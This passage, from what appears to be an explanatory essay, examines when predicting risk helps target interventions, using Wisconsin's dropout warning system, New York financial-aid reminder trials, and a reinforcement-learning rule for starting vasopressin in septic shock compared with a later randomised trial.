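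Their study examines Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, or DEWS, which the state's education department launched in 2012. About 90% of Wisconsin students finish high school on time, but in 2019–20 the rate was 75% for Black students and over 94% for White students, and the department wanted to narrow such gaps. DEWS estimates how likely public-school students in grades 5 to 8, roughly ages 10 to 14, are to graduate on time. It uses more than 40 inputs, including test scores, family income, race and school size, and combines many decision trees, so counsellors can't see how it reaches a score. According to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023), schools receive a list twice a year that marks each student green, yellow or red for low, moderate or high risk. The department advises schools to begin with the high-risk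 students, about 11% of the total, but doesn't require it.

### Accurate warnings, uncertain benefit

Perdomo and colleagues had the eighth-grade scores and later graduation records of about 215,000 students. Nearly 97% of those labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk. The AUC was 0.80. The scores were poorly calibrated and consistently understated students' chances of graduating, but students with higher scores graduated more often.

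The ranking was less fair between racial groups. White students with an 80% graduation rate had scores of around 0.35, while non-White students with the same graduation rate had scores closer to 0.6. A school that started with the lowest scores would therefore reach these White students first, although both groups were at equal risk.

To find out whether the warnings helped, Perdomo and colleagues compared students whose scores fell just on either side of a cut-off, the design that Gallo and colleagues used for hospital alerts. Labelling a student high-risk instead of moderate-risk raised the chance of on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6). Labelling a student moderate-risk instead of low-risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). The comparison included only districts that logged on to the system at least once a year,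 so districts that never logged on can't explain the lack of a clear effect.

Liu and colleagues summarise this as evidence of weak or null effects. But the interval also includes large gains, since five points is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. Only 1,888 students were close enough to the high-risk cut-off to be included, too few to distinguish such a gain from none. The comparison also misses any help that students on both sides of the cut-off received because of DEWS, and it doesn't cover the students at greatest risk, whose scores were far below the cut-off.

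Randomised trials of other early warning systems are not much more encouraging. In a trial with 73 schools and about 38,000 students in three Midwestern states, the schools that adopted a system had slightly less chronic absence after a year, but no fewer suspensions or students with low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. Neither trial ran long enough to follow new students to graduation.

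### How an accurate warning can change nothing

A dropout warning, like a sepsis alert, helps only if it leads to useful action that would not have happened anyway. Perdomo and colleagues suspect that Wisconsin's schools lacked the guidance and resources to turn warnings into effective help. Teachers may also have already known which students were struggling.

Even a school with money to spend may not learn from a forecast how to spend it. Liu, Barocas and colleagues show this with a small model in *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction*. Suppose students return for a second year of college only if they have enough time to study and know the necessary mathematics. Each student has a 25% chance of lacking time, because of a job, and an independent 25% chance of lacking the mathematics. Of 1,600 students, 900 will return. Of the other 700, 300 lack only time, 300 lack only mathematics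 and 100 lack both.

A perfect forecast identifies all 700. If the college tutors them all in mathematics, 300 will return because of it, but for the other 400 tutoring will solve only half the problem, or none of it. Giving all 700 financial aid instead, so that they can work less, would also bring back only 300. A mathematics test and a question about working hours would pick out the 300 who need only tutoring and the 300 who need only money, and the college could help all 600. Midterm grades might be a better predictor of who leaves than either measure alone, but they don't show whether a student is tired or unprepared.

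Combining data with a definite plan for helping students seems to work better. Liu and colleagues' working paper on prediction and intervention cites a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, in which a data-driven advising programme raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. The trial tested the data and the advice together, so it doesn't show how much the predictions contributed.

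### Whether schools need individual scores

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether Wisconsin could have done as well without scoring individual students. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores and local incomes, and tested both on about 40,000 students. Of the 11% of students whom the full model rated least likely to graduate, 61% graduated. The corresponding figure for the school-based model was 68%. Perdomo and colleagues argue that a programme that adds five percentage points to a student's chances of graduating would do as much good in either group, because both groups' graduation rates are far below 100%.

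This conclusion depends on the programme adding the same number of points for everyone. Suppose it has 1,000 places. The full model would give 390 of them to students who would otherwise not graduate, and the school-based model would give 320. If the programme enables one in eight of these students to graduate, it will prevent about 49 dropouts with the full model and 40 with the school-based one. But the school-based group had better attendance and test scores, so it might contain more students who could graduate with modest help. Perdomo and colleagues found no sign that the effect of a high-risk label differed between groups of students, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a difference.

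School-based targeting is cheap, anyone can understand it, and it suits help that only a whole school can receive, such as smaller classes. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts. The main drawback of targeting by school is that it misses struggling students in successful schools.

Perdomo and colleagues warn that their result may not hold elsewhere. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) cites a mathematical model by Shirali and colleagues in which targeting individuals beats targeting groups only if inequality between groups is low and the budget is high. Segregated Wisconsin fits that pattern, but *Who Pays the RENT?* (2025) found that individual targeting remained valuable even in a highly segregated city. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) cites an eviction-prevention study by Mashiat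 and colleagues in which outreach to individuals did much better than outreach by neighbourhood.

### Reminding New York students to renew their aid

None of the Wisconsin comparisons shows which students benefit most from help, but a large enough trial can. In 2017 and 2018, the City University of New York and the behavioural-science organisation ideas42 tested reminders to students at community colleges, which mostly offer two-year degrees. American students have to renew their application for federal financial aid every year, and those in the trial hadn't done so by February. The reminders were meant to get them to file by 30 June, a priority deadline but not a binding one.

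The experiment randomly assigned students to get either extra emails and texts or only their college's usual emails. Some of the texts gave the opening hours of an office that helped with the financial-aid form, and others pointed out what students might lose by not filing. More than 53,000 students took part, some of them in both years. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2024) analysed the results in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*. In 2017, with 25,167 students at three colleges, the reminders raised early filing by 6.4 percentage points, from 37% to 43% (standard error 0.6 points). In 2018, with 40,638 students at five colleges, they raised it by 12.1 points, from 38% to 50% (standard error 0.7 points). The standard errors are small enough to leave little doubt that the reminders worked on average.

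Athey and colleagues then asked which students the college should choose if it could remind only half of them. They used the 2017 data, where half of the students had been in the control group. Random assignment let them evaluate rules that nobody had followed. Whatever the rule, about half of the students had by chance been treated as it would have treated them, and their outcomes show what the rule would achieve. In symbols, for a policy π,

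E[Y(π(X))] = E[π(X) × D × Y / p + (1 − π(X)) × (1 − D) × Y / (1 − p)],

where D is 1 for students who were sent reminders and p is the probability of being sent them. With p = ½, each student whose assignment agrees with the rule counts twice and everyone else counts zero. Athey and colleagues used a refined version of this formula that reduces noise. They also learned each rule from nine tenths of the students and tested it on the remaining tenth, in rotation, so that no rule was judged on the students who had shaped it.

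| Which half gets reminders | Share of the benefit of reminding everyone |
|---|---|
| A random half | 50% |
| Those least likely to file without a reminder | Less than a third |
| Those with the largest effects according to a causal forest | 68% |
| Those with the largest effects according to a simpler model | 75% |

Sending reminders to the students who seemed to need them most would have worked less well than choosing students at random. It would have raised early filing from 36.5% to about 38.5%, whereas the causal forest's choice would have raised it to 41.2%. The half of students least likely to file accounted for less than a third of the benefit, so the other half accounted for more than two thirds. A college that guessed that reminders work best on students who were already likely to file would have done about as well as the causal forest. But before the trial, it would also have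 seemed reasonable to guess that they work best on the students least likely to file.

### The causal forest and the simpler model that beat it

An ordinary random forest averages many decision trees to predict an outcome. A causal forest adapts this method to estimate the CATE, the average effect of the reminders among students with the same recorded characteristics. Athey and colleagues' version draws 3,000 random samples of students and builds a tree from each. Each tree divides its students by one characteristic at a time, such as age or grades, using the division that makes the effect of reminders differ most between the two sides. The dividing stops when the groups get too small.

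To estimate the effect for a new student with characteristics x, the forest counts how often each student in the data ends up in the same final group as the new one. These counts become weights wᵢ(x), and the estimate is the weighted filing rate with reminders minus the weighted filing rate without them:

CATE(x) ≈ Σ wᵢ(x)Yᵢ / Σ wᵢ(x) [reminded] − Σ wᵢ(x)Yᵢ / Σ wᵢ(x) [not reminded].

The trees never use a student's own outcome to set that student's weight, a precaution called honesty. Without it, a tree would select groups in which reminders happened to look effective, and the same chance results would then inflate its estimate of the effect.

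In the 2017 data, the estimated effects ranged from about 0 to 15 percentage points. The forest detected real differences in effect but exaggerated their size. The characteristics it used most included age, grades, and the number of credits students had attempted and earned. Reminders had less effect on students who had left college by the spring, and splitting students by this one fact separated strong from weak effects about as well as splitting them into two groups by the forest's estimates.

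Effects are hard to estimate because they are differences between two rates, each with its own error. If half of a group of 400 similar students receive reminders, random variation alone gives the estimated effect a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which is large compared with the average effect of 6.4 points. The filing rate among the 200 students without reminders has a standard error of about 3.4 points, which is small compared with the rate of 37%. The same data can therefore give a decent forecast of who will file but a poor estimate of how much reminders help.

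The simpler model takes advantage of this. It first uses a random forest to forecast each student's probability of filing without a reminder, f(x). It then assumes that a reminder adds the same amount, β, to every student's log-odds of filing:

log(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × log(f(x) / (1 − f(x))) + β × D,

where P is the probability of filing. Apart from the forecast, only a, b and β have to be estimated. The college would remind the students whose probability rises most when D changes from 0 to 1.

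The simpler model's 95% confidence interval, 67% to 84% of the full benefit, overlaps the causal forest's, 60% to 77%, so the simpler model may not be better. Athey and colleagues also tried adding the forest's estimates to the simpler model, and this hybrid did no better. In simulations, the causal forest did better than the simpler model when effects varied much more between students, and relatively worse when the sample was half the size. Anyone can read the simpler model's second step, but the forecast in its first step comes from an opaque random forest. The reason to trust the two steps together is that they were tested against randomised outcomes.

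### Why students in the middle gained most

Suppose a reminder adds 0.5 to everyone's log-odds, which is roughly what it takes to move from 38% to 50%, as in 2018.

| Chance of filing without a reminder | Chance with a reminder | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.5% | 5.5 |
| 50% | 62% | 12 |
| 90% | 94% | 4 |

Perhaps students file when the benefit seems to outweigh the hassle, and a reminder reduces the hassle a little. If so, it changes the decision of students who were almost willing to file, but not of those who were far from willing, and many of those likely to file would have done so anyway. Limited reminders should then go to students with middling chances of filing. In New York, Athey and colleagues recommend starting with these students and leaving those with the lowest chances until last.

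The simpler model assumes this pattern, so it can't prove it alone. But when Athey and colleagues used a causal forest to estimate effects from the forecast alone, without assuming any particular curve, the resulting rule did almost as well. The pattern may not apply to stronger help. A text message can't do much for a student who has lost interest in college, but a scholarship or a personal tutor might, and the students at highest risk could then gain the most.

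A college would probably do best to send these reminders to everyone, since they are cheap and Athey and colleagues found no evidence that they discourage anyone from filing. The result about which students to target matters more for expensive help, such as a counsellor's time. Early filing is also only a step towards staying in college. If the students least likely to file would lose most by missing out on aid, counting the forms filed understates the value of reaching them.

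### Five more trials

In *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, Sharma and Wilder (2025) examined whether effect-based targeting also works better than risk-based targeting in other settings. They reanalysed five randomised trials: grants to very poor families in India, job training in the United States, small kindergarten classes in Tennessee, acupuncture for headaches, and liquorice solution for sore throats after surgery. In most of them, unlike in New York, people at higher risk tended to benefit more, but the relationship was uncertain. The job-training trial showed no visible relationship.

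When Sharma and Wilder estimated effects from the characteristics recorded in each trial, effect-based targeting clearly beat risk-based targeting only in the trial of small classes. It may also have been better in the job training trial. In the other three, they could not tell which strategy was better. Most trials are just large enough to measure an average effect, and finding who benefits most takes far more data.

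Their stronger result comes from a simulation that imitates a very good estimate of effects by giving the effect-based rule some information about how each person actually fared, which no real rule could know in advance. Effect-based targeting did better in all five trials. This probably overstates what better data could achieve, because people's outcomes include luck. A rule given children's test scores can pick those who simply had a good day, which no amount of data would let a school predict.

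Sharma and Wilder also tested the effect of confounding by deleting up to 40% of the data, removing some of the treated people who had done best and some of the untreated people who had done worst. This made the treatment look less effective than it was. In the simulation, effect-based targeting still did at least as well as risk-based targeting for total benefit. With the real characteristics, its advantage in the small-class trial shrank and eventually disappeared. Sharma and Wilder conclude that the lack of rich data is a bigger obstacle than confounding, and that large administrative datasets may be worth using despite some bias. Their conclusion is plausible for the kind of bias they created, but an analyst with ordinary records can't know the size or direction of the bias.

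Colleges may need less data than these trials suggest. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Casacuberta and Hardt that learning a good allocation can take less data than estimating how effects vary. A college that can remind half its students only needs to know which half would benefit more from a reminder.

### Helping the worst-off first

Some people would help those in greatest need even if others would benefit more. In the reminder example, the student with a 50% chance gains over twice as much as the student with a 10% chance. Someone who chose the second student because of need would have to value an increase in that student's chances more than twice as highly as the same increase in the first student's.

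Sharma and Wilder put such preferences into their comparison in two ways. In the first, they gave more weight to people at higher risk, with

weight ∝ exp(α × r),

where r is a person's place in the ranking by risk, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. If α is 0, everyone counts equally. If α is 2 log 2, or about 1.4, a person three quarters of the way up the ranking counts twice as much as someone a quarter of the way up. The second method, Nash welfare, multiplies everyone's outcomes together instead of adding them. A rise in income from 100 to 110 then counts as much as one from 1,000 to 1,100, so the same sum of money does more good for a poorer person.

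In the simulation, effect-based targeting still did better in all five trials when people at higher risk counted twice as much. Under Nash welfare, it did worse only for the grants in India, and only with severe confounding. Sharma and Wilder conclude that risk-based targeting is usually justified only by extreme weights, typically a ratio of 4.5 or more between the same two people. That conclusion holds much less well for the estimates a policymaker could really have made. For the Indian grants and the sore throats, risk-based targeting did at least as well with no extra weight on anyone. For the small classes, the ratio needed was about 12 with 5% of the data deleted but only 1.3 with 35%.

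These tests cover only the views of people who judge a policy by its outcomes. Sharma and Wilder acknowledge that no value of α will persuade someone who thinks the neediest have a right to help, however little it improves their lives.

An American programme predicts which unemployed people will use up their benefits and requires those at highest risk to attend training and job-search services. Liu and colleagues report that better predictions would not have improved the allocation by much, because the predicted length of unemployment was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. Giving the places to those at highest risk might still be right as a way to prioritise the worst-off. Liu and colleagues ask officials to defend such choices openly on moral grounds, rather than assume that they are also efficient.

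Choosing people by estimated effect can also be unfair. In data from Cook County, Illinois, supervised release before trial was estimated to improve court attendance more among white non-Hispanic defendants than among others. A judge who followed these estimates would be more likely to assign white non-Hispanic defendants to supervised release, which could help them if the alternative is jail and burden them if it is unconditional release.

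### What a better prediction is worth

*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) examines how much an agency that has decided to help the worst-off should spend on finding them. It uses the records of 274,515 German jobseekers, about 15% of whose spells of unemployment lasted over a year. An opaque model explained 15% of the variation in how long people were out of work, which is typical for such predictions. If an employment office used the model to choose which quarter of jobseekers to contact, it would find 56% of the long-term cases. It would have to contact about 40% of jobseekers to find three quarters of those cases.

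They then found that contacting another 10% of jobseekers generally identified more of the long-term cases than improving the predictions to explain another 10 percentage points of the variation. Better predictions mattered more when the office started with almost no ability to predict, or when both its predictions and its capacity to contact people were already close to ideal. The better investment also depends on what each costs. Finding people is useful only if the office can help them, which this study didn't measure.

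The opaque model added little. A four-level decision tree, small enough to print on one page, found only 1% to 8% fewer of the long-term cases. An office using the tree could make up the difference by contacting a few more people, and its caseworkers could explain every decision.

In their 2026 paper, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues extend the comparison to the quality of the help, such as the size of a cash transfer. An agency has divided its budget well when an extra euro would do equal good wherever it was spent. If an extra euro would do more good spent on caseworkers than on data collection, the agency should shift money to caseworkers. The researchers applied this method to German employment services and to cash transfers in Ethiopia. They found that the best investment depends on the programme's current state, so each programme needs its own calculation.

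Waiting for better predictions also means that some students leave before anyone helps them. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) argues that institutions focused on accuracy tend to collect more information when they should act early on weaker signals. *Waiting Buys Exactly Two Moments* (2026) uses a model in which each person has the same chance of failing in every period, and help prevents all later failures. Suppose 100 students each have a 30% chance of leaving school in any year, with four years to go. Helping them all immediately would keep 76 in school who would otherwise have left. After two years of observation, the school would know much better who was at risk, but 51 students would already have left, and help could keep only 25 more from leaving. This is a reason to use the simple facts about schools and districts that Perdomo and colleagues used, because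 they are available on the day a child enrols.

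## When to start vasopressin: learning a treatment rule from hospital records

Intensive-care doctors treating septic shock also have to choose between acting early and waiting to learn more. In septic shock, the body's response to an infection widens the blood vessels until blood pressure is dangerously low. Doctors first give norepinephrine, a drug that narrows the vessels. If norepinephrine alone can't keep blood pressure up, international guidelines suggest adding the hormone vasopressin, but they don't specify the dose of norepinephrine at which to start it (de Nadal, 2026, *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*).

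A forecast of who will die doesn't answer that question, so some researchers have searched hospital records for the treatment that leads to the best outcome. The most famous attempt was the AI Clinician of 2018, a model that recommended raising or lowering the doses of intravenous fluids and blood-pressure drugs. According to *OVISS*, a review of a later study on the critical-care website The Bottom Line, the model's developers concluded that its choices were better on average than doctors'. They based this on old records, without treating anyone on the model's advice. Critics objected that the records left out some of the doctors' reasons, and that few of the recorded patients had received the treatment the model would have chosen.

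The later study faces the same objections, although it concerns a single, narrower decision. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) learned a rule for when to start vasopressin. Under the rule, 87% of patients would have received the drug, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. Patients whose care matched the rule were less likely to die. In October 2026, however, researchers reported a randomised trial in which 3,959 patients with septic shock did no better when their hospital recommended starting vasopressin early.

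### How a computer learns a treatment rule

Reinforcement learning finds the actions that bring the most reward over time. A program can learn a game by trying moves, but it would not be allowed to experiment on patients in shock, so Kalimouttou and colleagues used records of what doctors had done. They built the rule from the records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals, all of whom were already receiving norepinephrine. They tested it on 628 other patients from those hospitals and on 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States.

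They divided each patient's stay into hours, up to a maximum of 120. The patient's state is what the records show in a given hour, such as age, blood pressure, norepinephrine dose, lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood in severe sepsis) and SOFA score, which rates organ failure from 0 to 24. The action is either to start vasopressin or to wait. The reward is a number of points, which The Bottom Line lists as follows:

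| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| The patient survives another hour | +1 |
| Lactate falls over the next six hours | +1 |
| Low blood pressure recovers within four hours | +1 |
| The SOFA score falls over the next six hours | +3 |
| The norepinephrine dose falls over the next four hours | +1 |
| The patient dies (applied to the final hour) | −20 |

The learning method, fitted Q-iteration, estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s and making the best choices afterwards:

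Q(s, a) = E[r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)],

where r is the reward for the current hour, s′ is the patient's state an hour later, and "max" selects the better of the two actions at that point. Kalimouttou and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so points lose 1% of their value for every hour of delay. The program starts with every Q at zero, so its first pass through the records captures only the points for the current hour. The second pass adds the first pass's estimates for the following hour, and each further pass looks one hour further ahead.

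Suppose patients in a certain state earn 3 points in the hour after starting vasopressin and reach a state worth 40, while patients who wait earn 1 point and reach a state worth 41. Starting is then worth 3 + 0.99 × 40 = 42.6 and waiting is worth 1 + 0.99 × 41 = 41.6, so the rule is to start. But doctors decided which patients got the drug. If some of their reasons aren't in the records, the one-point difference may reflect those reasons instead of the drug's effect.

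If doctors never started vasopressin in some state, the program has to estimate its value there from other states. Some estimates will be too high, and the "max" favours those. The Bottom Line notes that OVISS had no penalty for choosing actions that doctors had never taken in a given state.

The points also involve value judgements. The Bottom Line notes that a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours gets the same score for survival as one who dies there after 44 hours, since 44 − 20 = 24. Discounting makes late deaths count for even less, so a death at hour 120 subtracts only about 6 points when the total is calculated from the first hour. The Bottom Line also argues that the scheme counts some improvements twice, because the points cover several hours ahead and Q already includes future hours.

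At the 227 outside hospitals, the rule differed from practice in these ways:

| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who get vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| Median SOFA score at the start | 9 | 7 |
| Median lactate at the start (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

### Evaluating a rule that nobody followed

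Off-policy evaluation uses records made under one policy to estimate how people would fare under another. Kalimouttou and colleagues used a version called weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for doctors but matches the rule. Patient i's weight is

wᵢ = product over all hours of P(action under the rule) / P(action under doctors' usual practice),

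where "action" means what the doctor did in that hour. If Gᵢ is the patient's total reward, the estimated value of the rule is

Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

If the rule allows only one action in each state, a patient's weight falls to zero as soon as the doctor does something else.

As an example with one decision, suppose a hospital has 200 patients and wants to evaluate a rule that gives all of them vasopressin. The reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death.

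| | Low norepinephrine dose | High norepinephrine dose |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Given vasopressin by doctors | 10 | 50 |
| Survivors among those given it | 9 | 30 |
| Weight of each patient given it | 1 / 0.1 = 10 | 1 / 0.5 = 2 |

Of the 60 patients who got vasopressin, 39 (65%) survived. But most of the 60 were on high doses of norepinephrine and therefore sicker than average. The weighted estimate is (9 × 10 + 30 × 2) / 200 = 75%. If 81 of the 90 untreated low-dose patients and 30 of the 50 untreated high-dose patients survived, overall survival was also 75%, and vasopressin made no difference. An unweighted comparison would have made vasopressin look harmful, because 65% of treated patients survived, compared with 79% of the others.

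The ten treated low-dose patients account for half of the total weight. If one more of them had died, the estimate would have dropped from 75% to 70%. The effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ², is a common measure of how much information remains. It is about 33 here, so the estimate from the hospital's 200 records is about as precise as one from 33 patients who had all followed the rule.

Repeated decisions make this worse. If doctors have a 90% chance of agreeing with a rule each hour, only 8% of patients will receive care that matches it for 24 hours. In OVISS, doctors gave vasopressin to 2,362 patients for whom the rule also recommended it, but only 338 of them (14%) got it in the hour the rule specified. They make up less than 4% of all the patients for whom the rule would have started the drug.

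Kalimouttou and colleagues estimated that, across all the patients they used for testing, the rule would score 31 more points per patient than doctors' decisions (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). Among only the 628 patients held back from the California hospitals' records, the estimated advantage was 15 points (−48 to 129), which is too imprecise to show whether the rule was better or worse than the doctors there.

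The comparison of rules for sending reminders to New York students also used weighting, but random assignment had fixed each student's chance of a reminder. Hospital records don't contain the probability that a doctor would start vasopressin, so in OVISS, Kalimouttou and colleagues estimated it with a model that imitated doctors. The Bottom Line points out that they don't report how accurately the model imitated them. It adds that the method gives little weight to cases where the rule and the doctor disagreed. These are probably the difficult cases, where advice would matter most.

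### Why matching care might go with lower mortality

Kalimouttou and colleagues also compared deaths by whether the doctor had done what the rule recommended each hour, weighting the data to balance recorded differences between patients. When care matched the rule, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). About 41% of the patients at the outside hospitals died. At that death rate, an odds ratio of 0.81 would mean a fall to about 36%, which is a very large benefit from changing when doctors start one drug.

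Confounding could produce the same odds ratio even if vasopressin had no effect on survival. Suppose a rule would give the drug promptly to each of 1,000 patients. The families of 60 patients have decided against further treatment, so doctors don't add vasopressin, and 54 of the 60 die. Doctors give it on time to 340 of the other patients, and 119 (35%) die. They don't give it to the remaining 600, and 210 (also 35%) die. The death rate is then 35% among patients whose care matched the rule and 40% (264 of 660) among the rest, which gives an odds ratio of 0.81, although the decisions to limit treatment affected only 6% of patients.

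Kalimouttou and colleagues don't list decisions to limit treatment among their variables. One of their checks makes it less likely that such decisions explain the findings, because results were similar when they kept only patients who had received vasopressin at some point and for whom the rule recommended it. But patients who got it late may have been those who deteriorated while doctors waited, and the weights correct for this only as far as the records show it. They also lacked data on the source of the infection and how soon doctors dealt with it, for example by draining an abscess. They acknowledge that early vasopressin may be a sign of closer monitoring, which could itself improve survival.

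The kidney results add to the suspicion. When care matched the rule, the odds of needing a machine to do the kidneys' work were 53% lower. Kalimouttou and colleagues suggest that vasopressin may raise the pressure that drives filtration in the kidneys. But The Bottom Line reports that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin found little improvement in kidney problems, so such a large effect from better timing would be surprising.

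In de Nadal's study of 155 patients at one hospital, following a different protocol was also associated with lower mortality. The protocol was to start vasopressin when norepinephrine reached 0.25 µg/kg/min, and not before. Among patients whose doctors followed it, 30.6% died in hospital, compared with 52.6% of the others. After adjustment, departing from the protocol was associated with 2.27 times the odds of death (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 4.85). The published percentages imply that in 38 of the 57 departures, doctors withheld vasopressin after norepinephrine had reached the threshold, so the result doesn't contradict OVISS. But doctors may depart from any sensible protocol mainly when a case is unusual or going badly, which would make following it look beneficial even if it had no effect. De Nadal warns that confounding could explain the association.

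### How much hidden confounding it would take

A sensitivity analysis for hidden confounding estimates how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to change a study's conclusion. Kalimouttou and colleagues used the E-value, which for a risk ratio RR greater than 1 is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

For a ratio below 1, the calculation starts with its inverse. When the outcome is common, as death was here, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio. The inverse of 0.81 is 1.23 and its square root is 1.11, which gives an E of 1.46, the value that Kalimouttou and colleagues report. A hidden factor could explain the whole association if it was 1.46 times as common among patients whose care didn't match the rule and multiplied their risk of death by 1.46. The upper end of the confidence interval, 0.91, gives an E of 1.27, so a weaker factor could make the result statistically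 insignificant.

The E-value is a threshold, and judging whether real confounding exceeds it takes medical knowledge. The families' decisions in the example easily exceed it, because they occur only among patients whose care doesn't match the rule, and they raise the risk of death from 35% to 90%. An undrained abscess might exceed it too, so a threshold of 1.46 gives little reassurance in intensive care.

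Kalimouttou and colleagues also ran two tests in which they expected to find no association. In the first, they replaced the outcome with whether a death occurred in an odd or an even hour, and found no clear association (odds ratio 1.17, 95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.44). The test could expose a fault in the analysis, but it's a weak test for confounding, because families' decisions and close monitoring affect whether a patient dies, and there's no reason to expect them to affect whether the death falls in an odd or an even hour.

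The second, more informative test replaced the learned rule with one that always starts vasopressin two hours after shock begins. Matching this rule was not associated with lower mortality (odds ratio 1.10, 95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.30). If the learned rule looked good only because attentive staff start everything early, this rule should have looked good too. Three simple rules, such as starting when lactate exceeds 4 mmol/L, were associated with higher mortality than doctors' own decisions. These results suggest that the method does not automatically link a rule to lower mortality. However, the simple rules call for vasopressin in very sick patients, so confounding by severity may have made them look worse than they are.

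The association also depended on choices made during the analysis. When Kalimouttou and colleagues added information about hospitals and intensive-care units to the Pittsburgh data, the odds ratio was 0.87 and the confidence interval just included 1. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 gave an odds ratio of 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.11). The result was also not statistically significant when they divided stays into two-hour periods or gave all parts of the reward equal weight. A different γ, period length or reward can change the rule that the program learns, but none of these analysis choices changes what vasopressin does to a patient, so a doctor would want to know why the association depends on them.

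### What can be read from the rule

The learned rule is opaque, so Kalimouttou and colleagues used SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides a model's output among its inputs, to explain it. The four most important inputs were the time since shock began, the SOFA score, the norepinephrine dose and lactate. None of these is alarming, since doctors already consider them all. But the list would be the same whether time matters because vasopressin works best early or because doctors who start it early also give better care in other ways.

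A transparent version of the rule, such as a short table of doses and lactate levels, would let doctors spot strange recommendations, for example if a small rise in lactate switched the advice from "start" to "wait". The Bottom Line mentions that nothing in the method requires the rule to change smoothly or to follow physiology. A readable rule would also be easier to test, since staff could apply it without special software. But its numbers would still be subject to confounding because they would come from the same records.

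A causal diagram would deal with the confounding more directly. Its builder would draw arrows from the source of infection, families' decisions and the quality of monitoring to both the start of vasopressin and death, and would then have to say which of these factors the records contain. The Bottom Line lists other information that doctors may use and OVISS lacked, including heart ultrasound, patients' response to fluids, and how quickly colour returns to the skin after pressure. A diagram can't supply the missing data, but a hospital could use it to decide what to start recording.

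A diagram also shows why ordinary adjustment fails when treatment decisions repeat. The norepinephrine dose at noon influences whether a doctor starts vasopressin at one o'clock, so an analyst needs to adjust for it. But vasopressin given at ten o'clock may have lowered the noon dose, and adjusting for that dose would hide part of vasopressin's benefit. Kalimouttou and colleagues avoided this problem by weighting each hour's decision by how likely it was given the patient's recorded history, a method that relied on that history being complete.

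Researchers can also state the causal question before they analyse any records. *Effect of early adjunctive vasopressin initiation for septic shock patients* used target trial emulation, in which researchers describe the trial they would like to run, then imitate it with existing data. It examined whether starting vasopressin within six hours, compared with usual care, changes mortality in intensive care over 30 days. A doctor can understand and dispute that comparison much more easily than "matching the rule in each hour". Hidden confounding can still bias the answer.

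### What the randomised trials found

Two earlier trials tested vasopressin itself. According to NEJM Clinician, VASST (2008) randomly assigned 778 patients to low-dose vasopressin or more norepinephrine. It found no significant difference in deaths after 28 or 90 days. Patients with less severe shock seemed to do better on vasopressin, and Kalimouttou and colleagues cite this in support of starting it earlier. But the difference between the severity groups could easily have been due to chance (P = 0.10). VANISH (2016) compared early vasopressin with norepinephrine and focused on kidney failure. It also found no significant reduction in mortality, according to The Bottom Line.

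Both trials compared one drug with another, whereas OVISS examined when to add the second drug to the first. According to Critical Care Reviews, VASST also generally required patients to have been on norepinephrine or a similar drug for at least six hours. The OVISS rule would usually have started vasopressin by then. When Kalimouttou and colleagues published their study, no randomised trial had established when to start vasopressin.

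PRECIS-2's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Trial* describes a trial designed to answer that question. Thirteen American hospitals alternated each month between two recommendations, starting with one chosen at random. One was to add vasopressin once the dose of norepinephrine or its equivalent reached 0.1 µg/kg/min, and the other was to wait until it reached 0.4. Doctors could depart from the recommendation for any patient. The main outcome was death within 28 days.

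Europa Press' *Administrar antes un medicamento para el choque séptico no mejora la supervivencia* (2026) reports that survival and other measures of recovery were similar under the two recommendations among 3,959 adults treated in Utah and Idaho between February 2024 and July 2025. Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too weakly, was slightly more common with the earlier start, though the researchers found no meaningful effect on patients' recovery. Ithan Peltan, who led the trial, concluded that doctors can safely wait to see whether a patient gets worse before adding vasopressin. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) also reports that earlier use did not improve mortality or other outcomes.

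This is strong evidence against the simplest reading of OVISS, that doctors should start vasopressin earlier in most patients. VASSPR's two thresholds lie on either side of the median dose at which the OVISS rule would start vasopressin, and the upper one is close to the median dose at which doctors in OVISS started it. At a death rate near 40%, the odds ratio of 0.81 suggests a benefit of about five percentage points. With about 2,000 patients in each group, that difference would be about three times its standard error, ignoring the effects of grouping patients by hospital and month, so it should have been visible if most patients' treatment had differed between the two groups.

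VASSPR can't rule out a small benefit, because by the same rough calculation its 95% confidence interval would extend about three points in each direction. The two recommendations may also have led to the same care for many patients, either because doctors didn't follow them or because the norepinephrine dose never reached 0.1 or quickly passed 0.4. That would shrink any difference between the groups.

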